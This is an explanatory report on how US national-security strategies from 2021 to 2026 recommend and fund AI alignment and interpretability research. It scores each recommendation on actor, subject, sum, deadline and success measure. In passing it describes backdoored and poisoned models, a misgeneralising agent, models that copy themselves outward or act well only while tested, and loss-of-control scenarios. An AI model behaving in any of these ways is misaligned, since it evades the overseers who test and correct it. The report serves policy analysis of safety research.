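# Public funding for AI alignment and interpretability research in national-security AI strategy documents

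## What is being funded, and how a recommendation becomes money

Public funding for AI alignment and interpretability research pays for work on getting AI systems to pursue the objectives people set for them and on explaining why those systems produce the outputs they do. Since 2021 the subject has appeared in national-security strategies and reports, whose recommendations to governments mostly concern other matters, such as attracting engineers, keeping advanced chips from rivals, and stopping foreign spies from stealing AI models. One hypothesis is that recommendations to fund alignment research are rarer and vaguer than those on talent or theft. Testing this hypothesis requires separating overlapping terms and tracking recommendations, which can stall at several points before any researcher receives a grant.

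The usual case for public funding rests on companies' commercial incentives. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers and two co-authors, published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that competition for market share leaves companies little reason to move scarce staff and computing power into alignment. It concedes that developers do have a commercial interest in alignment, since poor alignment could limit their products' uses. It also concedes that outsiders can hardly judge whether a company's efforts are adequate, so the shortfall is inferred from incentives and nobody has measured it.

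### Five terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the objectives its developers or operators intend. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things. This differs from ordinary unreliability, such as the software timing error that let a Scud past a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. Engineers can find and fix that kind of error in the code, but a misaligned targeting system has no faulty line to remove because its behavior came from training. A more capable version may only be better at finding the wrong targets.

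Misalignment can also stay hidden during testing. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent on obstacle courses that always had a coin at the right-hand end. The agent reached the coin every time, but only because it had learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge.

Interpretability research explains why an AI model produces its outputs, including by examining its internal workings. For the coin agent, it would mean discovering the rule "go right" before anyone moved the coin. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes a use closer to intelligence work. When alliances shift or governments fall, a model still relies on the facts in its training data, so an analyst could receive an assessment that treats a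 deposed government as an ally. Interpretability research might show how the model stores the outdated fact, and engineers could then correct that fact alone. The memo argues for more research partly because existing editing methods tend to damage the model's performance.

AI control has a broad and a narrow meaning. In US policy documents, it covers techniques that keep an AI system's behavior within human intent. *AI Forge* (2026), the research agenda of a program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, refers to systems that "reliably execute human intent". Technical researchers often use the term more narrowly, to mean staying safe even if the system is misaligned. For an AI agent that works with files at several classification levels, control research in the narrow sense designs safeguards that keep secret material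 out of unclassified folders, whatever the agent is trying to do. CNAS recommends testing such safeguards by giving a team of people the powers a misaligned model would have, such as reading and sending email, and asking them to find a way to cause harm that the safeguards miss.

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working as intended when someone is attacking or deceiving it. DARPA describes attackers who slip a very small number of altered files into the huge collections of text and images used to train models. The damage may appear only under particular operational conditions. An image classifier with such a hidden flaw, called a backdoor, might recognize enemy vehicles correctly for years but fail whenever a vehicle carries a certain painted mark. A model poisoned this way can behave like a misaligned one, and some of the same tools detect both, but misalignment can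 arise without an attacker.

Weight security is the protection of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft. If a military cyber unit used a model to find flaws in foreign software, a foreign intelligence service that copied the weights would have the same tool without paying to train it, and could retrain it to drop any restrictions. Guarding the weights does not improve the model's behavior, so a well-guarded model can still be misaligned. The two concerns overlap in one case. CNAS warns of models that copy themselves to outside computers, and the measures that prevent theft would also help there.

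### The same research under other names

Officials often ask for alignment research without calling it that. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic university research outside medicine, runs AI Forge jointly with DARPA. Its *AI Forge* page describes the goal as AI that is "significantly more reliable and predictable in high-stakes settings". Under the heading of control, DARPA's agenda lists training objectives that fail to capture what people want, and skills that carry over to new situations while the intended goal does not, as happened with the coin agent. A later version of the agenda, on the AI Forge site that GovSignals hosts, adds an "AI Assurance" heading for work on when continued trust in a system is justified.

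Policy documents also use the word "alignment" when they are not discussing alignment research. In the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 (reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), one passage on "alignment" concerns whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, while the section that requests research on poorly understood models uses the words interpretability, control and robustness. A Pentagon glossary quoted by CNAS defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. This differs from pursuing the operator's objective, since a model could reflect widely shared values and still pursue something else.

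In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST later dropped "Safety" from the title of its AI consortium, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* connects to a wider move away from the term. On September 29, 2026, the president made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order applies to new reports and policy documents but not to earlier ones, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. CAISI has already become CAISSI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move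 to White House*. Anyone who searches federal documents for "AI" will miss a growing share of what agencies publish from autumn 2026 on.

A count of recommendations therefore depends on the search terms used. Searching only for "alignment" finds too few, but adding "reliability" and "trustworthiness" brings in too many, because officials also use those words for ordinary software testing, privacy and fairness. Later sections classify each request by the work it describes, whatever its heading. A request counts as alignment research if the work would help a system pursue its intended objectives or reveal whether it does. Interpretability usually qualifies, while research aimed solely at outside attackers counts as adversarial robustness. Some cases are borderline, and another reader could classify them differently.

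### From advice to award

In the United States a recommendation passes through up to four further stages: authorization, appropriation, solicitation and award.

Before Congress acts, the executive branch has to request the money. The Federation of American Scientists describes one way this can happen for interpretability research. A White House council makes the subject a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research. The Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget, then sends departments a memo telling them to follow the plan. DARPA and NSF write budget requests that reflect it, and Congress reviews them. Interpretability can be dropped at any of these steps without anyone publicly rejecting it.

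Congress's part has two steps, authorization and appropriation. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* defines an authorization as a provision of law that defines the government's authority to act, which can include creating or continuing a program. An appropriation supplies the funds. The constitutional power lies in the appropriation, while the two-step sequence comes from House and Senate rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012). An authorization may name a dollar amount or allow "such sums as are necessary", and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* describes either form as guidance on the level of funding. Congress can authorize $100 million for alignment research and then appropriate all of it, a tenth of it, or none. Press reports that a bill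 "provides" money for research often refer to an authorization.

DARPA can start a program on a topic that no statute names, because it has standing authority to fund research and an annual appropriation to do so. A White House recommendation addressed to DARPA can therefore become a program fairly quickly, but the new program competes with DARPA's other projects for the same appropriation.

Once it has funds, the agency issues a solicitation, a public call for proposals. It may first publish a request for information to learn who could do the work, without committing to anything. AI Forge began with such a request. According to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, universities' replies would shape a later solicitation for abstracts, which would end in a pitch day.

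The award is the last step, and most applicants never reach it. One example is the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a long-running Pentagon program for basic science. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that in the 2026 round, expert reviewers read 451 short white papers, invited 74 full proposals and chose 20 teams, or about one in 23 of those who first applied. The teams share $150 million, an average of $7.5 million each over five years, but continued payment depends on research progress and future appropriations.

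### What a document can oblige anyone to do

An executive order binds executive branch officials, and Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page describes such orders as directives to take or stop some action. A January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) gave named White House officials 180 days to submit an AI action plan, which appeared that July. But a president cannot appropriate money by executive order. The "Super Intelligence" order in the Hindustan Times text applies "subject to the availability of appropriations" and creates no right enforceable in court.

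A strategy is weaker than an order. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, the three White House officials who signed the Action Plan, said its objective was to "articulate policy recommendations". An agency head who ignores a recommendation breaks no law but may lose the president's favor. That risk can be enough to make agencies comply, because their heads serve under the president and write their budget requests under White House instruction.

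A department that pays for a study, or a Congress that sets up a commission, does not have to act on the findings. The proposals gain legal force only when legislators put them in a bill or officials with budgets adopt them.

The CNAS paper does not commit even CNAS, which takes no institutional positions and attributes its publications to their authors alone. The paper relies instead on the authority of the Action Plan. It recommends that NSF, DARPA and the intelligence agencies' research arm look for promising alignment research "consistent with" the Plan, so an official already inclined to agree can cite the Plan in support.

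### Five questions for a recommendation

To compare documents this different, the later sections ask the same five questions about each recommendation: who acts, on what research, with how much money, by when, and how success is judged. A question counts as answered if the recommendation is specific enough for an outsider to check years later whether that part was carried out. It counts as partly answered if the recommendation narrows the possibilities without settling on one. The test is a reading aid, not an established scale. The examples below apply it to two invented sentences, one written the way strategies often are and one like a statute.

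| Question | "Invest in trustworthy AI" | "DARPA shall spend $50 million by September 30, 2028, on detecting backdoors in models trained on unvetted data" |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | No one named | DARPA |
| On what research? | A desired quality, no problem stated | Detecting backdoors |
| How much money? | No sum | $50 million |
| By when? | No date | September 30, 2028 |
| How is success judged? | No measure | No measure |
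| Score | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A single grant to one university would satisfy a recommendation to "invest in trustworthy AI", so nobody could show that the government had failed to follow it. DARPA could clearly fail to meet the statutory sentence, but it could also comply by spending the full sum on methods that detect nothing, which is why the fifth question is there. A further clause would fix this, for instance by requiring CAISI to plant backdoors in test models and publish the share that the new methods find.

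Recommendations tend to specify some details of funding and omit others. The Federation of American Scientists memo names the actors (a White House council, Congress, DARPA and NSF) and the research (interpretability, with its uses spelled out), but gives no sum. It ties its first step to the 2025 update of the national research plan but sets no date for spending. It also raises the idea of standard metrics for interpretability, while calling them potentially premature.

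The score measures precision, not legal force. A think-tank writer can answer all five questions in a paragraph that binds no one, while Congress can create a lasting program, authorize "such sums as are necessary" for it, and lose the point for money. A strategist who cannot know which method of detecting misalignment will work also has good reason to name the problem and leave the rest to program managers. DARPA does something like this when it publishes fifteen research challenges and plans to revise them every six months. Because a vague strategy can lead to a precise program, each score should appear with a record of the money that followed.

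### The choice of documents

This report compares official strategies, government-commissioned reports, and papers from security think tanks, all from 2021 to 2026 and nearly all American. The Alignment Project, a British grant program, is included as a contrast because it funds alignment research under that name.

The documents are not a random sample. They are prominent, public and in English, so classified strategies are missing. The selection may also favor alignment, since a paper that discusses it at length is easier to find and more likely to seem relevant than one that ignores it. Percentages drawn from this set would therefore describe only the set. We can still check whether each document names an actor, a sum or a date for alignment funding, and whether it is more exact about talent or the security of model weights. One document that is precise about alignment funding would refute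 the claim that none is, but it would not show how common such documents are.

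## Official US strategies before 2025: the 2021 commission and the 2024 memorandum

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and national defense. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. NSCAI's *The Final Report* appeared in March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It contains sixteen chapters of conclusions, along with "Blueprints for Action" that set out steps for individual agencies. NSCAI claimed in the introduction to have given "as much specificity as possible", including draft laws and executive orders. A general reluctance to give details is therefore unlikely to explain why a chapter lacks a sum or date.

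### What the commission wanted researched

Chapter 7 of the NSCAI report, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, takes its central phrase from an engineering standard that defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". The commission warned that if AI systems fail unpredictably, commanders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. Its examples were the systems of the time, which recognized objects or classified data. Such systems are unreliable near the limits of their competence, and their operators cannot easily tell where those limits are. A classifier trained on tanks in the desert might label a snow-covered tractor a tank, with no sign of error.

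The commission asked the government to spend more on research into AI security and robustness. It added that the same investments "should also advance the interpretability and explainability of AI systems", so that users could judge whether a system was operating as intended. It also called for more research on testing, because methods designed for older equipment cannot show that an AI system will perform as intended around people and other machines. Under the rule adopted earlier, interpretability and this kind of testing count as alignment research, but protection against attackers does not.

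NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the blueprint for chapter 11, has a more detailed list. The commission told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to favor research areas that companies might neglect, an argument CNAS would make about alignment five years later, and gave eleven examples. The one on testing includes "improved methods to explore, predict, and control individual AI system behavior", so that systems working together do not produce harmful surprises. Another, on risk assessment, includes standard ways to measure interpretability. The rest range from privacy to understanding complex visual scenes, and the last is progress "toward more general AI".

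The commission recommended that Congress raise non-defense spending on AI research from about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020 to $32 billion in fiscal year 2026, and provide a further $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's AI research. It did not divide either sum by subject, so Congress could have followed the recommendation by appropriating the full $32 billion, even if almost none of the money went to interpretability.

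### Where the commission put its sums

NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* has 63 lines, one of which comes from chapter 7. That line is $21.5 million a year for officials responsible for AI ethics and safety, each with two supporting staff, across the main national-security agencies. The money would pay for oversight of AI use, and none of it is for research. The closest lines in other chapters are $25 million for AI testbeds at NIST and $1.2 million for independent centers to test national-security systems that could affect people in the United States.

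The commission estimated costs even for small, specialized projects. It proposed $1 million for tracking public opinion abroad and an additional $60 million to $80 million for DARPA to authenticate media and detect disinformation. The DARPA item specified an agency, a technical problem and a spending range, so the commission could have used it as a model for an item on interpretability. However, all its figures were initial estimates, and the general AI budget would presumably have funded some interpretability research.

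The commission budgeted separately for its talent proposals. The best known was a Digital Service Academy, which ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* describes as modeled on the five military service academies. Students would owe five years of government service after graduating, according to Federal News Network. The commission proposed $40 million to start the academy, $16 million for a reserve corps of part-time technologists, and a one-time $8.2 billion for a new National Defense Education Act. It also wanted green cards for everyone who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited American university, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

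The 2021 commission proposed an AI Innovator Award, for which NSF would choose 10 to 20 researchers a year and give each about $5.5 million over five years. Winners would spend three-quarters of their time on research of their own choosing. After seven years, NSF would assess whether to expand the program. Interpretability researchers could have won the award, but so could researchers working on other topics, such as faster image recognition.

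| Question | Interpretability and testing research | Digital Service Academy | AI Innovator Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Partly: a White House office sets priorities for several funders | Congress, by creating a new institution | Congress and NSF |
| On what? | Partly: two broad subjects among eleven priorities | A university that trains technologists for government | Five-year awards to leading AI researchers |
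| How much money? | No separate sum | $40 million to start | About $125 million a year at full size |
| By when? | No separate date | Funding from fiscal year 2022 | Funding from fiscal year 2022 |
| How is success judged? | No measure | Partly: graduates owe five years' service | NSF review after seven years |
| Answered in full | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The scores come from the chapter summary, the chapter 11 blueprint and the funding table, and they support this report's hypothesis. However, a new academy is easier to cost than a line of research because it is a single institution with a payroll and a building. The media-authentication proposal shows that this difference in subject does not explain the whole gap.

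General research funding fell far short of the commission's plan. When the commission reported, Congress was already close to the National AI Initiative's existing goal of a little over $1 billion a year across three non-defense agencies, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. Schmidt complained to reporters that the White House had accepted an earlier recommendation to spend more on AI but had taken the money from other sciences. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work, wrote in a white paper that by September 2024 federal spending on AI research was still far short of the $32 billion target (SCSP (2024)). For fiscal year 2025, federal agencies requested $3.3 billion, according to NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research. That was about a fifth of the commission's $16 billion target for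 non-defense research that year, even though the request included several Pentagon offices.

### The 2024 memorandum

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25. The commission could only make recommendations, but the memorandum directed departments to make more use of AI, protect the American AI industry, and manage the technology's risks.

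The order on research directs eight bodies to "prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness" where appropriate and lawful: the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, NSF, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. This work "may include research on interpretability", but the agencies are not required to include it. Other optional topics include formal methods (mathematical proofs that software meets its specification), privacy technology, and the social effects of labeling synthetic images. Under a companion order, the same eight bodies are to prioritize research on the "security, robustness, and reliability" of AI systems and controls. Neither order sets a deadline or a funding amount for research.

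An agency could therefore comply without funding any interpretability research, for example by funding a study of how people respond to labels on fake videos. The memorandum did help interpretability research indirectly, by directing NSF to keep sharing computing power and data with universities, nonprofits and independent researchers through a pilot project, the National AI Research Resource. Some of those researchers study interpretability, but they had to compete with everyone else for the computing power.

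Biden was much more specific about testing. He gave the AI Safety Institute, since renamed, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier AI models before their release. The tests had to cover help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and the ability to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". Within 270 days, and every year after that, the institute had to report its findings to the president, including whether its testing methods were adequate. NSA and the Department of Energy also had deadlines for their own classified tests. Most of these tests measure what a model can do if someone misuses it, so a model that lacks a dangerous skill can pass them and still pursue the wrong objective. Testing also does not fix the problems it finds.

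The memorandum also set deadlines for work on talent and foreign spying. Within 90 days, the national security adviser had to convene agencies to look for ways to speed up visas for people working with sensitive technologies. Within 180 days, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers had to analyze the AI talent market at home and abroad. The staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help spot threats to American AI developers. Intelligence officials had 180 days to list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise weak points in the AI supply chain.

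| Question | Safety and interpretability research | Analysis of the AI talent market | Review of intelligence on spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Eight named bodies | Chair of the Council of Economic Advisers | National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| On what? | Partly: safety and trustworthiness, possibly including interpretability | Talent in the United States and overseas | Threats to the American AI industry |
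| How much money? | No sum | No sum | No sum |
| By when? | No date | 180 days | 90 days |
| How is success judged? | No measure | No measure | No measure |
| Answered in full | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The gap is narrower than in the commission's report, and narrower still in practice, because the memorandum's deadlines mostly apply to meetings, reviews and lists. Biden set no deadline for the more important order that three departments use "all available legal authorities" to bring skilled people to the United States. He also set none for the order that the committee screening foreign investment consider whether a buyer would gain access to AI training techniques or "critical technical artifacts". The memorandum uses that term for material that would make powerful AI much cheaper to recreate or use, a description that fits a model's weights. Still, Biden could have issued an equally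 modest order with a deadline for research, such as asking NSF to report within 180 days on what each agency spent on interpretability.

### The memorandum's legal status

President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, two days before NSM-25's 90-day deadlines on visas and spying, so his administration was left to carry out nearly every dated order in it. On June 5, 2026, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. NSPM-11 attributes slow adoption of AI to "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations.

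The replacement still orders agencies to prioritize research on the reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability of AI. It no longer uses the word "interpretability", but it defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what this report calls alignment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. These definitions make the subject clearer than it was in 2024, although a researcher who wanted to explain a model's internal workings would now have to present the work as a means of steering or monitoring the model.

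The new order is less exact in other respects. It replaces the eight named bodies with "agencies" and again sets no sum, date or measure of success. The orders around it carry 120-day deadlines, which expired on October 3, 2026. By then officials had to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government and form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. The protection was to cover distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. A president from the other party, writing for a different purpose, thus kept the same imbalance, with firmer orders on talent and security than on research.

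### What agencies were already funding

Three of the eight bodies in Biden's order had supported relevant research for years: NSF, the Pentagon through DARPA, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence through the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). An order to prioritize such research could therefore leave existing work largely unchanged.

DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. It paid university and company teams to build systems that could give reasons for their outputs, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that led to a classification. Psychologists then studied whether the explanations helped people. The program's managers concluded that people preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough to need them. The effort of reading explanations could also make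 people perform worse. The teams released software tools along with their papers. They worked mainly on image classifiers and agents in simulated environments, and the program ended before large language models came into wide use.

This work also had a narrower aim than most current interpretability research. Highlighting part of an image may satisfy an analyst without showing how the model reached its answer. A researcher looking for a hidden objective in a model needs to know what the model computed, whether or not the explanation suits an operator who must decide quickly.

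In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program on adversarial robustness. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team. The program produced a public testbed called Armory, on which researchers could run the same attacks against different defenses, and a set of about a thousand photographs of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. Its public tools dealt mostly with images, video and sound. GARD falls outside alignment research because it focused on defending against attackers.

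IARPA's TrojAI program, which also began in 2019, looked for the hidden triggers, or backdoors, described earlier. NIST prepared collections of AI models, some clean and some with a planted trigger, and gave them to research teams without saying which was which. Some teams searched for an input that would suddenly change a model's answers, while others looked for telltale patterns in the weights. NIST scored their detectors and published the results. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones used language tasks and eventually large language models. TrojAI thus had the measure of success that both strategies lacked. Misalignment would be harder to score this way because the testers knew what they had planted, and nobody has that knowledge about an objective that arose by accident in training.

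NSF came closest to funding alignment research directly. In 2023 it opened a grant program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with a planned budget of $20 million, part of it from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to show how their work would make a whole system safer, including in conditions its designers had not foreseen. NSF announced a first round of $10.9 million that autumn. The program covered any system that learns from data, including language models, robots, and vehicles. Its results are mostly academic papers. Its full budget, spread over several years, equals about 0.6 percent of what federal agencies requested for AI research in fiscal year 2025 alone. NITRD's budget table puts all AI research in a single column, so a similar share cannot be calculated for interpretability as a whole.

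## Reports on AGI, 2024 and 2025

The 2021 commission had mostly image classifiers in mind, and Biden's memorandum dealt mainly with how people might misuse frontier models. Between March 2024 and March 2025, four reports aimed at American officials took up artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Misalignment in such a system could be far worse than a targeting error, because the system might keep people from correcting it or switching it off, an outcome security writers call loss of control. Even the writers who feared this most did not always ask for alignment research.

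### A request for alignment money

In November 2022 the State Department commissioned a study of AI risks from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. DailyAI puts the cost at $250,000. The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris wrote the study with Mark Beall, who told VentureBeat that he had once headed AI policy at the Defense Department. Over thirteen months they consulted more than 200 people in governments, cloud computing companies, AI safety groups and the leading AI companies. The study appeared in March 2024 with a notice that its views were the authors' own.

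Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, concentrate on two dangers, the use of advanced AI as a weapon and loss of control through "AGI alignment failure". They propose five lines of effort:

- interim safeguards, including export controls and an observatory to track AI development;
- government preparation, through training, warning indicators and contingency plans;
- national investment in technical safety research and standards;
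- a new regulatory agency that would license AI development, backed by civil and criminal liability;
- safeguards in international law, with an international agency to check compliance.

Under the third line, the government would directly fund safety and security research, "including AGI-scalable alignment research". The term presumably means methods that would still work on a system more capable than its makers. AI companies now train their models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rater can tell whether a summary matches a one-page memo, but probably not whether a 10,000-line program contains a deliberate flaw, so a method that depends on human ratings may fail when a model becomes most dangerous.

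The Gladstone report justifies public funding with the claim that investment in AI capabilities is outpacing work on safeguards. Its evidence comes largely from interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy who reviewed all 284 pages in *On the Gladstone Report*, found the claim plausible but poorly supported. He noted that the report quoted three people on the companies' lack of countermeasures, and that a skeptic could assume these were the three most worried of the 200 interviewees. He wanted to know what share of interviewees thought their own company was unprepared.

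Mowshowitz also says the plan divides the research by the access it requires. Some work can use publicly available models, and the government should share the results with everyone. Other work needs the companies' proprietary models, and the government could pay for that access and build secure facilities for it. National-security work needs models without restrictions and must take place in classified settings, so researchers could publish little of it.

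This division addresses a conflict between weight security and alignment research. A university team needs the weights of a company's newest model to study its internals, but the company has good reason to keep them secure. A secure facility would let outside researchers work on the model without taking a copy. Mowshowitz supported the funding but warned that delay, bureaucracy and poor targeting could make it ineffective or even harmful.

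The report did not treat testing as a substitute for this research. By Mowshowitz's account, it warned that a test can never prove a capability absent, that developers can game tests, and that a capable model might recognize a test and behave well until it ended. The tests Biden ordered seven months later would have the same weaknesses.

The plan's summary does not specify which agency should fund alignment research, how much it should spend, or by when. It is more specific about regulation, naming the proposed agency the Frontier AI Systems Administration and giving an example of a target for its rules. Under worst-case assumptions, anyone starting from scratch should need 18 months to train a model equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time.

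The full plan also sorts models into tiers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Mowshowitz objected that the top tier, which the plan classed as too risky to develop, began at 10^25 operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25. In a comment under his review, Gladstone replied that every number was an example, because any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Even so, the examples gave critics something to dispute, and a sample budget for alignment research could have done the same.

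Gladstone AI followed the plan with a policy guide for Congress in June 2024. The company says its main requests were licensing, legal liability and whistleblower protections.

### A race without a budget

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, published its annual report on November 19, 2024. MeriTalk reported that the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. It also recommended that the Pentagon give the project national priority.

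The commission was no more exact about money than Gladstone had been. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that it stressed partnerships between government and industry but offered no specific investment strategies. Its comparison to the Manhattan Project implies a very large sum. The original project consumed 0.4 percent of US economic output, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), and the same share today would exceed $100 billion. Since the commission put no figure on its own top priority, the absence of a figure for alignment research in other documents cannot by itself show that the research was considered unimportant.

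The recommendation's main sentence sets AGI as the goal without mentioning research on controlling it. On a literal reading, the program would succeed if the United States built the first AGI, even if nobody could control it. On a more generous reading, a country acquires a capability only when it can use it, which would require a system that follows instructions. An alignment researcher inside the program could argue for funds on that basis, but the program's manager would also be under orders to win a race, and every chip assigned to alignment would be unavailable for making the system more capable.

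Critics challenged both the project and the claim of an AI race behind it. A freelance journalist's essay, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the evidence for a race "threadbare". Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the project would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. They pictured a desert compound, easily visible to satellites, that China would have strong reason to sabotage because Beijing would expect either American dominance or an American accident. They also doubted that anyone could tell when the program had finished, because AI abilities develop unevenly. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems yet miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

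### Loss of control among five problems

Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon, testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on March 25, 2025. He drew his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), from a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. He began by asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

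"Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems," a 2025 RAND paper, lists the sudden appearance of a decisive weapon, broad shifts in national power, non-experts gaining the means to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act with agency, and instability as countries race. It treats loss of control as part of the AI agency problem, and so gives it the same standing as the four dangers that come from people.

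NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of one of Mitre's talks, reports that he also warned that easing one problem could worsen another. If a government delays a powerful model for six months to check that it obeys its operators, it lowers the risk of losing control but may give a rival time to build a decisive weapon first. Alignment research could ease this trade-off if it produced faster and more reliable checks before the race became acute. It could also worsen the trade-off, because governments may rush to deploy a system they believe they can control.

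The five problems are a way of comparing strategies and include no tasks or budgets, so the five questions cannot be used to score them. RAND was more direct about spending in a separate study of how to protect model weights, warning that adequate security could require large investments "starting today" (RAND).

### Deterrence instead of a research program

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. No government had commissioned it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission. At the time, Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies and works for the Pentagon. They wrote for states in general, though most of their practical advice concerns the United States.

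*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) mainly proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence modeled on nuclear standoffs. If one country tries to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals first spy on the project, then covertly spoil its training runs, then attack the data center's cooling or power. As a last resort, they could bomb it. A government that expects this response has little reason to start. The paper also proposes controls to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and measures to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

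*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes three ways people could lose control of AI. Society could gradually hand over decisions until it could no longer take them back, or one person could deliberately release a dangerous AI agent. The paper's greatest concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Its example is 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, probably too fast for people to follow. According to the paper, losing control would be "highly likely and the default" if anyone started such a process at full speed.

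Hendrycks and colleagues ask for no public money for alignment research. They explain this by distinguishing tame problems, which have clear limits and a test for success, from wicked ones. They consider making current AIs follow instructions a tame problem. Steering a population of AIs that keeps redesigning itself is a wicked one, they argue, because every safeguard changes the situation it was meant to handle, so no laboratory can solve it once and for all. Their table of threats and responses lists deterrence as the response to losing control of this process, and it does not list research as the response to any threat.

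Deterrence addresses a risk that grants cannot, which is that a government afraid of losing a race might switch off even good safeguards. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Manhattan Project physicists accepted a risk of three in a million that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and it warns that governments in an AI race might accept a risk above one in ten. Reducing the fear of falling behind could therefore do more for safety than more research papers.

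*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the standoff as unlikely to last for decades, and its preferred outcome is a slow recursion under international supervision. That would require better safeguards than exist now. According to the paper, developers can reward good behavior in a model's outputs, which may only teach it to hide its bad preferences, or they can intervene directly on its internal workings. They can also cut the model off from outside networks and watch it for signs of deception. The paper calls current methods for adjusting a model's capabilities and values "only moderately dependable". An appendix states that many critical safety problems "require dedicated research" and advises safety researchers on what to study, but the paper does not specify who should pay them.

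One of their legal proposals depends on the same missing interpretability research. They want AI agents to have a duty not to lie, meaning not to state what they know to be false, and argue that testing makes lies easier to establish in an AI than in a person. But a false answer alone does not show a lie. An investigator would also need evidence of what the model represented internally when it answered.

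*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for government subsidies for domestic chip factories, which cost more than factories in Taiwan. For scale, it notes that China spends the equivalent of a US CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American chipmaking, every year. It also recommends special immigration routes for AI scientists. To protect model weights, it proposes measures such as stricter background checks and a program for sharing intelligence about hackers with AI companies. These measures are aimed at terrorists and rogue insiders because, the paper argues, stopping the most capable states would take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies rely.

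The table scores the requests in these documents on the five questions. It omits the problems RAND describes because they contain no request. The Gladstone scores come from the plan's summary, and the commission's scores come from the wording of its top recommendation.
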